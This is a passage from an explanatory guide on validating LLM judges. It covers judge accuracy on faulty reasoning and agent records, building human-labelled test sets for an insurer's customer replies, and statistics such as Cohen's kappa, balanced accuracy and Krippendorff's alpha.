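| Claude Opus 4.7 (frontier) | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (frontier) | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (frontier) | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |

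Comparing these figures with a 50% chance baseline would be misleading, because ties count as failures. Random scores on a fine scale would succeed about half the time, whereas Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of 140 reasoning faults. It can hardly have scored the faulty version higher every time, so it must have given most pairs the same score. Counting ties as failures is reasonable, because a judge that gives both versions the same score has not detected the fault, but this is a different weakness from scoring the faulty version higher.

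Judging a single step or passage instead of the whole record helped every judge that *Time to REFLECT* tested both ways. On reasoning faults, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.7% to 20.0% and GPT-5.4's from 37.1% to 55.7%. The narrower view gives the judge the altered step. In real use, nobody knows which step is faulty, so the judge has to check them all, and each check could raise a false alarm. Some faults, such as a report gradually drifting off topic, are also easier to recognise in the whole record.

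*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could tell if an agent's work met a single criterion. The 2,458 examples came from research reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens, and from records of coding agents, which averaged about 49,400. Two groups of people labelled every example independently and then settled their disagreements. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

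| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (frontier) | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (frontier) | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (frontier) | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (small) | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (small) | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best frontier judges scored close to the human annotators, whose scores may be slightly inflated because their labels helped determine the final labels. Qwen3.5-9B, a recent small judge, was within seven points of the best judge on research reports but 18 points behind on coding records. A user who tested it only on reports would therefore underestimate how far it trails frontier judges on the longer coding records.

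Three frontier models appear in both studies, so the difference in their results must come mainly from the tasks. As in the specialist fields, a precise criterion left the judge less to work out. *Time to REFLECT* gave the judge general scoring dimensions and required it to notice an unspecified fault and lower its score for it. Frontier judges are evidently much better at answering a precise question about a long record than at finding unspecified faults in it.

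### Mistakes in applying criteria to agent work

Peng and colleagues read the frontier judges' explanations for their wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of mistake. The judges sometimes accepted partial evidence as if the work met the whole criterion. At other times they invented requirements, such as the use of particular wording.

Suppose a criterion requires the agent to run all the tests after its last change. If the agent ran them, made one more edit and then stopped, a judge that accepts partial evidence would pass it. If the agent did everything correctly but did not announce that the tests had passed, a judge that invents requirements might fail it.

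The same model can be strict on one kind of task and permissive on another. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were more permissive, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting. On average, these models shared only 16% of their errors on reports and 21% on coding records. Someone who replaces one with another of similar accuracy should therefore expect different mistakes.

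Prompts that demanded complete and explicit evidence had mixed effects. On coding records, such a prompt raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, a stronger open model, by 9.2 points. Both changes are large enough to take seriously, but the comparisons used only a fifth of the examples, or about 170 coding records, so differences of a few points mean little.

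Asking a judge about several criteria in one call saves money because the judge reads the record only once. This changed accuracy only slightly for research reports, but for coding records every judge tested lost accuracy, often more than ten points, when a call included four or five criteria. A user who plans to combine criteria should also combine them in the test.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

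When an agent fails, its developer wants to know which step was responsible. Finding that step in the agent's record is called failure attribution. People may disagree about which step was responsible, a difficulty that is mostly absent when locating errors in mathematical solutions.

Suppose a coding agent reads an outdated settings file at step 4, writes code that relies on it at step 19 and sees the tests fail at step 30. One reviewer might blame step 4, and another might blame step 19 because the agent could have checked the file's date first. Whether a judge that names step 19 is correct would depend on which reviewer's label is used.

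Reviewers therefore need a rule for choosing a step before they start labelling, such as picking the earliest step whose correction would have let the agent succeed. Applying this rule may require rerunning the agent from that step, and the new run could fail for a different reason. If two people using the same rule still choose different steps in many records, a low score for the judge may reflect problems with the labels as much as problems with the judge.

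Even with good labels, the judge has to find the step that caused the failure among many sound ones, and agents often make mistakes that they later correct. A judge that names the first mistake in the record may pick a real error that didn't contribute to the failure. The test should include records with corrected mistakes, as well as successful runs, where there is no failure to explain.

### Matching the test to the job

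The test should reproduce the job that the judge will do. For matching, the judge should beat accepting everything by a clear margin.

A test of error detection needs complete solutions as long as those the judge will assess in use, including many sound ones. Suppose a judge rejects 4 of 50 sound solutions with about five steps and 17 of 50 with about 20 steps. Overall it rejects 21%, but it may be usable for the short solutions and is clearly unsuitable for the long ones. A test with only short solutions would not show the higher rejection rate on long ones.

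When testing how well a judge locates errors, it helps to count separately its exact hits, its near misses and the error-free solutions in which it reports an error. Two prompts worth comparing are one that asks directly for the first error and one that asks for a verdict on every step. In *HARD2VERIFY*, the step-by-step prompt helped GPT-5 locate errors, but the results for small judges were mixed.

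For agent work, some examples should meet part of a criterion and others should meet all of it in an unexpected way, since these are the cases that frontier judges get wrong. A small judge needs this test on records as long as the real ones. If its accuracy falls as the records get longer, the user can try giving the judge only the relevant part, such as the commands the agent ran after its last edit. A program has to select that part reliably, because the judge cannot detect a fault in something it never receives.

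## Build the set of human-labelled examples

All the tests described so far compare a judge's verdicts with labels that people or a program supplied. A company's own outputs come without labels, so the company has to create the labels itself. Suppose an insurer wants a judge to check the 10,000 replies its model writes to customers each month, about 10% of which are faulty.

### State the decision

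The insurer should first write down what it will do with the verdicts, because that determines which replies it needs to label. If the judge will hold back faulty replies before customers see them, the insurer needs many faulty replies, and enough sound ones to measure how often the judge would hold one back by mistake. If the judge will compare two candidate models, the insurer needs faulty replies from both, since the judge's error rates may differ between them.

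For some decisions the insurer doesn't need a judge. If people read 620 random replies and find 62 faulty, they know the failure rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. A judge is worth testing when the question will come up repeatedly, or when every reply needs its own verdict.

### Sample real outputs

The insurer should pick replies at random from the system's own records, over a period long enough to include its usual mix of topics. Questions that staff invent for a test tend to be tidier than those customers write. With each reply, the insurer should save whatever else the judge will receive in use, such as the customer's message and the policy document, and record the date, topic and version of the candidate.

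If the model sent almost the same reply to 50 customers, the insurer learns little more from labelling all 50 near-duplicates than from labelling one.

### Work out how many faulty outputs the test needs

Only faulty outputs tell the insurer anything about sensitivity. The usual formula for the number required is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the sensitivity the insurer expects, *d* is the margin of error it will accept, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of 10 points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01, or about 62. The number of random outputs that people must read to find 62 depends on the prevalence.

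| Prevalence | Random outputs for a 10-point margin (62 faulty) | Random outputs for a 5-point margin (246 faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 310 | 1,230 |
| 10% | 620 | 2,460 |
| 2% | 3,100 | 12,300 |

These are averages. If 10% of outputs are faulty, about half of all samples of 620 would contain fewer than 62 faulty outputs, and the insurer would need a sample of about 720 for a 90% chance of finding at least 62.

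### Add rare and costly failures, and record the weights

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates a problem with purely random samples using 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective. A proportional sample of 100 contains two defects, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The alternative is to label 40 of each kind and reweight the results.

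However, nobody knows which replies are defective before labelling them, so in practice the insurer has to oversample replies that show signs of risk. It might take extra replies to customers who complained, or on topics where a mistake is expensive. Suppose 2,000 of the month's 10,000 replies show such a sign. The insurer labels 160 of these and 240 of the rest.

| | High-risk replies | All other replies |
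|---|---|---|
| Replies in the month | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Replies labelled | 160 | 240 |
| Weight (replies that each labelled one represents) | 12.5 | 33.3 |
| Faulty replies found | 64 | 6 |
| Faulty replies the judge caught | 56 | 3 |

Without the weights, 17.5% of the replies appear to be faulty, and the judge appears to catch 84% of those (59 of 70). Both figures are too high for the month as a whole. With the weights, the 70 faulty replies represent 64 × 12.5 + 6 × 33.3 = 1,000 replies, or 10% of the month's total, which is the true rate. The 59 that the judge caught represent 800, so its sensitivity is 80%.

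Enrichment saves less labelling than one might expect from the 70 faulty replies it yields, because six of them represent a fifth of all faults. The margin of error on the judge's overall sensitivity is about 11 points, compared with about 12 for 400 random replies. The gain is larger for high-risk replies alone, where we can estimate sensitivity to within 8 points from 64 faulty examples, while a random sample of 400 would have contained only about 32. Enrichment also helps more when faults are rarer, as long as the signs of risk still identify most of them.

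The judge's own flags are a poor sign of risk if the insurer uses nothing else to choose examples. Every fault in the sample would be one the judge had already caught, so the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

Some serious failures have not happened yet, such as telling a customer that a cancelled policy is still in force. Staff can write a few examples of these by hand. The examples represent no known share of real replies, so they cannot be weighted, and the insurer should report the results on them separately.

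### What a slice of 30 can show

The insurer will probably want separate results for particular topics, and a topic may have only 30 examples. The table gives the range of true sensitivities compatible with different results, at 95% confidence.

| Faulty outputs in the slice | Judge catches | Plausible true sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (67%) | 21% to 94% |
| 30 | 9 (30%) | 17% to 48% |
| 30 | 24 (80%) | 63% to 90% |
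| 30 | 30 (100%) | 89% to 100% |
| 62 | 50 (81%) | 69% to 89% |

Thirty faulty outputs are enough to reject a very bad judge, but too few to confirm that a judge is good unless it catches nearly all of them. Thirty per topic are also too few to rank topics by how well the judge catches faults. If it catches 24 of 30 faults in motor insurance and 18 of 30 in travel insurance, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 23 points, so it could be due to chance.

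A slice of 30 *outputs* gives much weaker evidence. If 10% of outputs are faulty, the slice contains about three faulty ones, as in the first row of the table, and almost any judge could have produced the result in that row.

### Choose the labellers

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of human labeller with two model judges in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They used SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that three experts in summarisation and five paid crowd workers had each scored from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The table shows agreement with the experts' median score, measured by Krippendorff's α. Like κ, α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but it also works for rating scales.

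| Criterion | Crowd median | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Consistency with the article | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 |

On three of the four criteria, both judges were far closer to the experts than the crowd was. A low score against the crowd's labels would therefore have been weak evidence that the judges were poor.

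The negative figures overstate how poorly the crowd judged the summaries. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a median fluency score of 5, so anybody who used the middle of the scale would usually disagree with them, even with a reasonable sense of which summaries were better. Consistency scores were also mostly high. Coherence is the fairest comparison because the experts' scores were spread more evenly, and the crowd's agreement with them on coherence was no better than chance. The crowd also gave similar scores on all four criteria, which suggests the workers were recording one general impression.

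This would have been hard to detect from the crowd's labels alone, because labellers who share the same wrong idea of the task can still agree with one another. According to figures that Haldar and colleagues cite from SummEval, the crowd workers agreed with one another slightly more (α = 0.49) than the experts did in their first round (0.41).

SummEval is one dataset of summaries by older systems, so it doesn't show that crowd workers are always unsuitable. But the dietitians and psychologists in the 2024 study by Szymanski and colleagues also differed from lay people. The insurer should have claims handlers judge whether a reply states the policy correctly, though customers may be better at judging whether it is easy to understand.

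### Write the rubric and revise it on a pilot

Labellers need criteria as precise as the ones a judge needs. Jarmak recommends that experts in the field also supply exclusions and examples. The insurer's experts might have to say whether a reply is faulty if it gives the right excess but omits a policy exclusion that doesn't affect the customer.

People rarely think of all such rules in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners graded the outputs of a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. Their criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of fault, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which most items were proper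 nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether to allow that.

Drift in grading criteria makes early and late labels inconsistent. One participant failed some outputs only to stay consistent with earlier grades, which made those labels wrong. Another said everyone should have to look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria.

In a later study, experienced users also discovered their criteria gradually while looking at outputs. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, watched 12 people who already used model judges at work score patient records, essays, products or CVs. The nine people in the earlier study worked for up to 40 minutes on an unfamiliar task, so they might have been expected to change their minds.

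Most of this can happen in a pilot, before the real labelling starts. Two or three labellers grade perhaps 40 outputs separately, compare their answers and rewrite any rule they read differently, then repeat the process with new outputs. Seeing the judge's scores can help at this stage. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts in teaching compared a chatbot's outputs with a judge's ratings of them, and their criteria became more descriptive.

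A better rubric can improve agreement between reviewers. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, reviewers who used a refined rubric reached an α of 0.75, compared with 0.32 in earlier work with the original criteria. The two datasets differed in size, so the rubric may not explain the whole gap.

If a rule changes after the pilot, the labellers should relabel every output it affects. They should not grade anything a program can check. Several participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* didn't trust their own grades on things like word counts.

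### Outputs with more than one defensible label

Even with a careful rubric, a rater could reasonably accept more than one label for some outputs. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy and show, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, that it can lead a user to choose the wrong judge. Rating indeterminacy differs from disagreement between raters, who may each be sure of a different answer.

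Most labelling tasks force people to choose one label, which hides their doubt. Suppose that of 100 replies, 20 are plainly rude, 50 are plainly polite, and 30 could be read either way. The labellers have to choose, and they call all 30 ambiguous replies polite. Judge A flags the rude replies and the ambiguous ones. Judge B flags only half of the rude ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged | 50 | 10 |
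| Agreement with the forced labels | 70% | 90% |
| Agreement if the insurer wants doubtful replies held back | 100% | 60% |

Judge B scores higher against the forced labels, although judge A does exactly what the insurer wants. The labellers and judge A resolved the same doubt in opposite ways.

Guerdan and colleagues used 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, with at least three human ratings per item. They had nine commercial models rate each item in two ways, by giving one label and by giving every label that could reasonably apply. They then picked the best judge by various measures of agreement and tested how well it filtered outputs and estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen by agreement with forced single labels performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by comparing full sets of acceptable labels.

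An earlier version of the paper compared eight models as judges of toxicity. Mistral Small ranked first on full sets of labels but second from last on forced labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced labels, although its filtering decisions agreed with people's 30% less than Mistral Small's did.

The human data in this comparison are partly simulated. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often those people would also have accepted another label. They tried a range of values based on how the models behaved. The study therefore shows how badly the choice of judge can go wrong, but not how often this happens. On one task, the same judge came first either way.

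Guerdan and colleagues recommend a remedy that takes little work, which is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. The insurer can then decide whether to hold back doubtful replies. If it already has forced labels, it can ask people to label about 100 items both ways and use the results to estimate how raters resolve doubt when they have to choose. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as having full sets of both kinds of label.

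The test should include outputs whose correct label is in doubt. Leaving them out makes the test easier than the judge's real task. The VERDICTS labels, for example, exclude responses without a clear consensus.

### Have several people label each output

Two or three people should label each output independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels. Someone who sees that the judge passed an output may look less hard for faults, which would inflate the measured agreement. Hiding which candidate produced the output also helps. So does asking about one criterion at a time, because some of the practitioners in the 2024 study struggled to keep all their criteria in mind.

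When faults are rare, even a careful labeller's mistakes can badly distort the results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and one labeller is right 95% of the time on faulty and sound outputs alike. That person would label 95 of the faulty outputs and 45 of the 900 sound ones as faulty. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96% would flag about 78 of these 140 outputs, so its measured sensitivity would be 56%. Using the majority label of three such people would raise this to about 75% if their mistakes were independent. Real labellers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult outputs, so the improvement would be smaller.

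After everyone has finished, the labellers can discuss their disagreements, or a senior colleague can decide. Either way, somebody should record which rule settled each case, and the insurer should keep the original labels next to the final ones. SummEval's experts reached an α of 0.71 only after a second round in which they corrected their scores, so the corrected scores alone would make the task look much clearer than the experts first found it. The insurer also needs the original labels to compare the judge's disagreements with those between people.

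### Split the labelled outputs

The insurer will want to adjust the prompt after seeing the judge's mistakes, so it should split the labelled outputs into two parts before running the judge. It can use one part as often as it likes while adjusting the prompt. It should use the other, the test part, only once, when the prompt is final.

If the insurer used the same outputs to choose a prompt and to measure its sensitivity, the measured sensitivity would be too high. Suppose it tries 20 prompts on 62 faulty outputs, and every prompt has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best one would score about 89% by luck. Real prompts share many of their errors, so the bias is usually smaller, but it is always upward.

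The sample sizes above apply to the test part. The insurer might therefore keep the 400 replies in the enriched sample for the test and label another 100 for adjusting the prompt. The pilot outputs can go with those 100, since people have already used them to write the rubric.

Related outputs should stay on the same side of the split. Haldar and colleagues divided their 1,600 summaries at random within each score level, using 1,280 to train a statistical model on the judges' internal states and 320 to test it. The summaries came from 100 articles, so the same articles appeared on both sides. They acknowledge the risk of this overlap, and found that which article a summary came from explained almost none of the variation in the experts' scores. A company can avoid the overlap by putting all the replies to one customer, or about one document, on the same side.

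Disagreements that people happen to notice are good for adjusting a judge but unsuitable for the test part. The tool that Chopra and colleagues built, for example, lets users correct a score while looking at it and then tracks accuracy on the corrected examples. Those examples are neither random nor labelled blind, so they can't be used to estimate how often the judge errs on the rest.

### Whether the labelling cancels the saving

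In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) point out that testing a judge against people incurs the cost that the judge was supposed to avoid. They also say that each new judge model, task or field needs a new test.

How much this matters depends on how many outputs the judge will grade. If a reply takes five minutes to label, three people need 125 hours in total to label the same 500 replies. One person would need 833 hours every month to read all 10,000 replies. The test therefore takes 15% as long as reading one month's replies, and the insurer can keep using the judge in later months until something important changes. Using two labellers, with a third only where they disagree, would reduce the labelling time to about 90 hours if they disagreed on 15% of the replies.

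If the insurer had only 1,000 replies to grade, the objection would be right. Labelling 500 of them three times takes 1,500 readings, so it would be less work for one person to read all 1,000 once.

Other models can't replace the human labellers. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a procedure that clarified rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with each other but no more with people. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that agreement among judges is not enough to validate them, because models can share a preference for fluent but inaccurate text.

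Models may still help to find bad human labels. Huidrom and Belz took three published human evaluations. Other researchers had repeated each one twice and got contradictory results. In all three cases, groups of models agreed strongly with one repeat and disagreed with the other, which suggests that something had gone wrong in the repeat they disagreed with. The evidence is thin because one of the evaluations compared only three systems and the groups shared some models.

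The insurer could use the same idea to choose which labels to recheck. But if its people recheck only the labels that differ from the judge's, every correction will move the labels towards the judge's. They should also recheck a random sample of the labels that match, without knowing which ones match and which differ.

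## Measure agreement, repeatability and order effects

Once people have labelled the test outputs, the user can run the judge on the same outputs and compare its verdicts with the labels. Several statistics can summarise this comparison, and the same judge can look excellent on one and poor on another.

Suppose the insurer tests a judge on 200 replies, 20 of which its claims handlers have labelled faulty.

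| | Handlers: faulty | Handlers: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags** | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| **Judge passes** | 12 | 174 | 186 |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

**Percent agreement** is the share of replies on which the judge and the handlers give the same verdict. Here it is (8 + 174) ÷ 200, or 91%. A judge that passed every reply would score 90%.

**Cohen's κ** subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

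κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the handlers each kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. The handlers call 10% of replies faulty and the judge flags 7%. By chance, both would choose "faulty" for 0.10 × 0.07 of the replies and "sound" for 0.90 × 0.93, which adds up to 84.4%. So κ is (0.910 − 0.844) ÷ (1 − 0.844), or 0.42. For a judge that passes everything, κ is 0.

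**Balanced accuracy** is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The judge catches 40% of the faulty replies and passes 96.7% of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy is 68%, compared with 50% for a judge that passes everything.

Sensitivity is the most useful of these figures for an insurer that wants to stop faulty replies, because it shows that 12 of the 20 faulty replies would have reached customers. But with so few faulty replies, its 95% interval runs from about 22% to 61%, and balanced accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points.

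### Why κ depends on prevalence

Now suppose the share of faulty replies changes while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| Prevalence | Agreement | κ | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 10% | 91% | 0.42 | 68% |
| 20% | 85% | 0.44 | 68% |
| 50% | 68% | 0.37 | 68% |
| 90% | 46% | 0.11 | 68% |

Agreement falls steadily as faults become more common, because this judge is much better at passing sound replies than at catching faulty ones. κ rises and then falls. With *P* for prevalence, *F* for the share of outputs the judge flags and *J* for sensitivity + specificity − 1, the formula for κ becomes

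κ = 2*P*(1 − *P*) × *J* ÷ [*P*(1 − *F*) + *F*(1 − *P*)]

*J* describes the judge, *P* describes the test set, and *F* depends on both. At a prevalence of 50%, κ equals *J*, which is 0.37 here. When faults are very rare, even a few false alarms outnumber the faults the judge catches, and κ falls towards zero.

Two equally good judges can therefore get a κ of 0.24 on one test set and 0.42 on another. The insurer would also get a different κ from an enriched sample than from its ordinary replies, unless it weighted the results.

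### The case for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues argue that people should choose between pass/fail judges by balanced accuracy. It doesn't change with prevalence, it gives the same result whichever class counts as positive, and it gives both kinds of error equal weight. They also object to κ because it measures consistency between two raters, whereas a test of a judge should measure its accuracy against the truth.

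One of their examples compares two judges on 1,000 outputs, 83 of which break a rule.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76% | 57% |
| Specificity | 85% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| κ (calculated from their counts) | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

B scores higher on accuracy and κ, and A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge because its higher *J* preserves more of the true difference between two candidates' failure rates. But A also flags more outputs, which makes the standard error of its flagged rate about 24% higher than B's. Its *J* is about 25% higher, so at this prevalence the two judges would be about equally good at detecting a small difference between candidates.

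In 75.2% of 100,000 simulated sets of three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the candidates best, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation did not include κ. It also drew the judges' error rates at random from 0 to 100%, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing, which would be unusual on a real shortlist.

Balanced accuracy is the best single summary for most pass/fail judges, because users can compare it across test sets with different proportions of faults, provided the faults are equally hard to detect in each set. It doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes, so Collot and colleagues also recommend looking at the separate error rates.

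κ remains useful for comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, as long as both figures come from the same outputs.

### Statistics for scales and several raters

Ordinary κ treats every disagreement alike, which wastes information when the judge gives scores. **Weighted κ** penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

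Weighted κ often penalises each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two scores. Suppose people score 100 summaries for invented facts, giving 50 a 0, 30 a 1 and 20 a 2. Two judges each give every score as often as people do, and each matches people on 80 summaries. The first judge's 20 errors all confuse 0 with 1, and the second's all confuse 0 with 2. Ordinary κ is 0.68 for both, but weighted κ is 0.84 for the first judge and 0.34 for the second.

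**Krippendorff's α** has a similar form, 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It handles more than two raters, missing labels and different types of scale. Its chance term pools the raters' label frequencies, as the older Scott's π does. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, switched from κ to π because κ takes each rater's own frequencies as given, and so only partly penalises a judge for being more lenient than people. The choice between κ and π hardly matters in the 200-reply example, where both are 0.42, but the gap widens for a judge that is much stricter or more lenient than people.

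**Rank correlation**, usually Spearman's, measures how closely the judge's ranking of outputs matches people's. It suits fine scales, such as 0 to 100, where exact matches are rare.

Exact agreement and rank correlation can both mislead when most scores are the same. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on feedback from an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Two commercial judges each gave over 90% of the responses the top score for relevance. In the main comparison, they gave identical scores 92% of the time, but their rank correlation was only 0.56. The near-constant scores inflated the agreement and lowered the correlation.

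| Grading format | Main statistics | Also check |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, or each criterion in a rubric | Sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy | κ, if comparing with human raters |
| Choice between two outputs | Percent agreement and κ | Both orders, and how the statistics treat ties |
| Short scale, such as 0 to 2 | Weighted κ | How often each score occurs |
| Fine scale, such as 0 to 100 | Rank correlation | Average difference from human scores |
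| Several raters, or some labels missing | Krippendorff's α | Results for each rater |

Percent agreement is safer when the judge chooses between two outputs, because the user can randomise their order. A judge that always chose the first output would then score only about 50%.

### A high correlation can hide a constant error

If a judge scores every output exactly 10 points higher than people do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs. The extra points wouldn't affect a ranking, but they would affect a decision to release only outputs that score above 70.

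A judge can rank candidates much as people do even when it agrees with them only moderately on individual answers. Thakur and colleagues compare such a judge to a strict teacher who marks everyone down but still ranks them correctly. They had thirteen judges mark nine candidates' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect. Mistral 7B agreed only moderately with people (a Scott's π of 0.66), but its ranking of the candidates correlated with the human ranking at 0.98. A program that searched each response for the reference answer did about as well, with 0.64 and 0.99.

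These correlations are less impressive than they look. The candidates ranged from a basic 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-4 Turbo, and with nine candidates, swapping one neighbouring pair in the ranking still leaves a correlation of 0.98. The models are also old, but high correlations can be misleading for newer judges too. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored unaltered school essays from 1 to 6. Its rank correlation with the expected scores was 0.958, but its scores were off by 0.9 points on average. The sample had only ten essays, so the exact figures mean little.

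Percent agreement can also hide a constant error, because it doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes are mostly lenient or mostly strict. Users should therefore report the average difference between the judge's scores and human scores for each candidate.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 general models as judges choosing between two answers. They collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons labelled with people's preferences, JudgeBench 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench 2,981 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives κ, with each judge's rank in brackets.

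| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Qwen 3 8B (small) | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |

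Eleven of the 21 judges changed rank by at least four places between benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B moved by 15. Some of this movement is noise. On MT-Bench, all 21 judges had a κ between 0.376 and 0.511, with a margin of error of at least 0.03 for each, so the order of many judges in the middle is uncertain. On JudgeBench, κ ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. It rose across successive OpenAI models, from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4, but the same models scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench. MT-Bench scores are therefore of almost no use in choosing a judge for work with right and wrong answers.

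Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could. Qwen 3 8B answered without reasoning, so it might score higher on JudgeBench if it reasoned first.

They also ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same comparisons. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, with an α of 0.992 between runs, but it had the strongest order bias. Across both orders, it chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Swapping the two answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable on MT-Bench (0.958), but swapping the answers changed only 4% of its verdicts there and 2% on JudgeBench.

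Answer length mattered much less than answer order. The correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the answers was below 0.011 for every judge, although the researchers tested only one prompt.

They recommend five steps before anyone uses a judge:

1. Report κ or α next to percent agreement, and treat κ or α as the main figure.
2. Run every comparison in both orders and measure the order bias.
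3. Repeat the test at least three times, with temperature (the setting for randomness) at 0 and without reusing stored responses.
4. Test on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that the order bias is below 0.10.

The last threshold is lenient, as it lets one position win almost 60% of the time. A company with its own material needs to change the fourth step most, because two public benchmarks can't replace a test on its own labelled outputs. For a pass/fail judge, κ should not be the main figure unless the test set has the same proportion of passes as the job.

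### Whether 85% agreement means a κ of 0.48

On MT-Bench, every judge's κ was 34 to 41 points below its percent agreement. Norman and colleagues conclude that percent agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate, because a judge with 85% agreement has a κ of about 0.48.

MT-Bench has three possible labels: a win for either answer, or a tie. If chance agreement is one third, as the paper assumes, 85% agreement gives a κ of (0.85 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) = 0.775, rather than 0.48.

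The discrepancy arises because the percentage leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while κ appears to include them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, allows agreement to be calculated with or without ties, but both figures must use the same method to be compared fairly.

Working backwards from a κ of 0.48 gives the agreement on all comparisons, ties included. The table does this under two assumptions.

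| | Chance agreement is one third | Judge never calls a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without human ties | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement on all comparisons | 65% | 69% |
| κ on all comparisons | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Part of the gap due to leaving out ties | 20 points | 16 points |
| Part of the gap due to correcting for chance | 17 points | 21 points |

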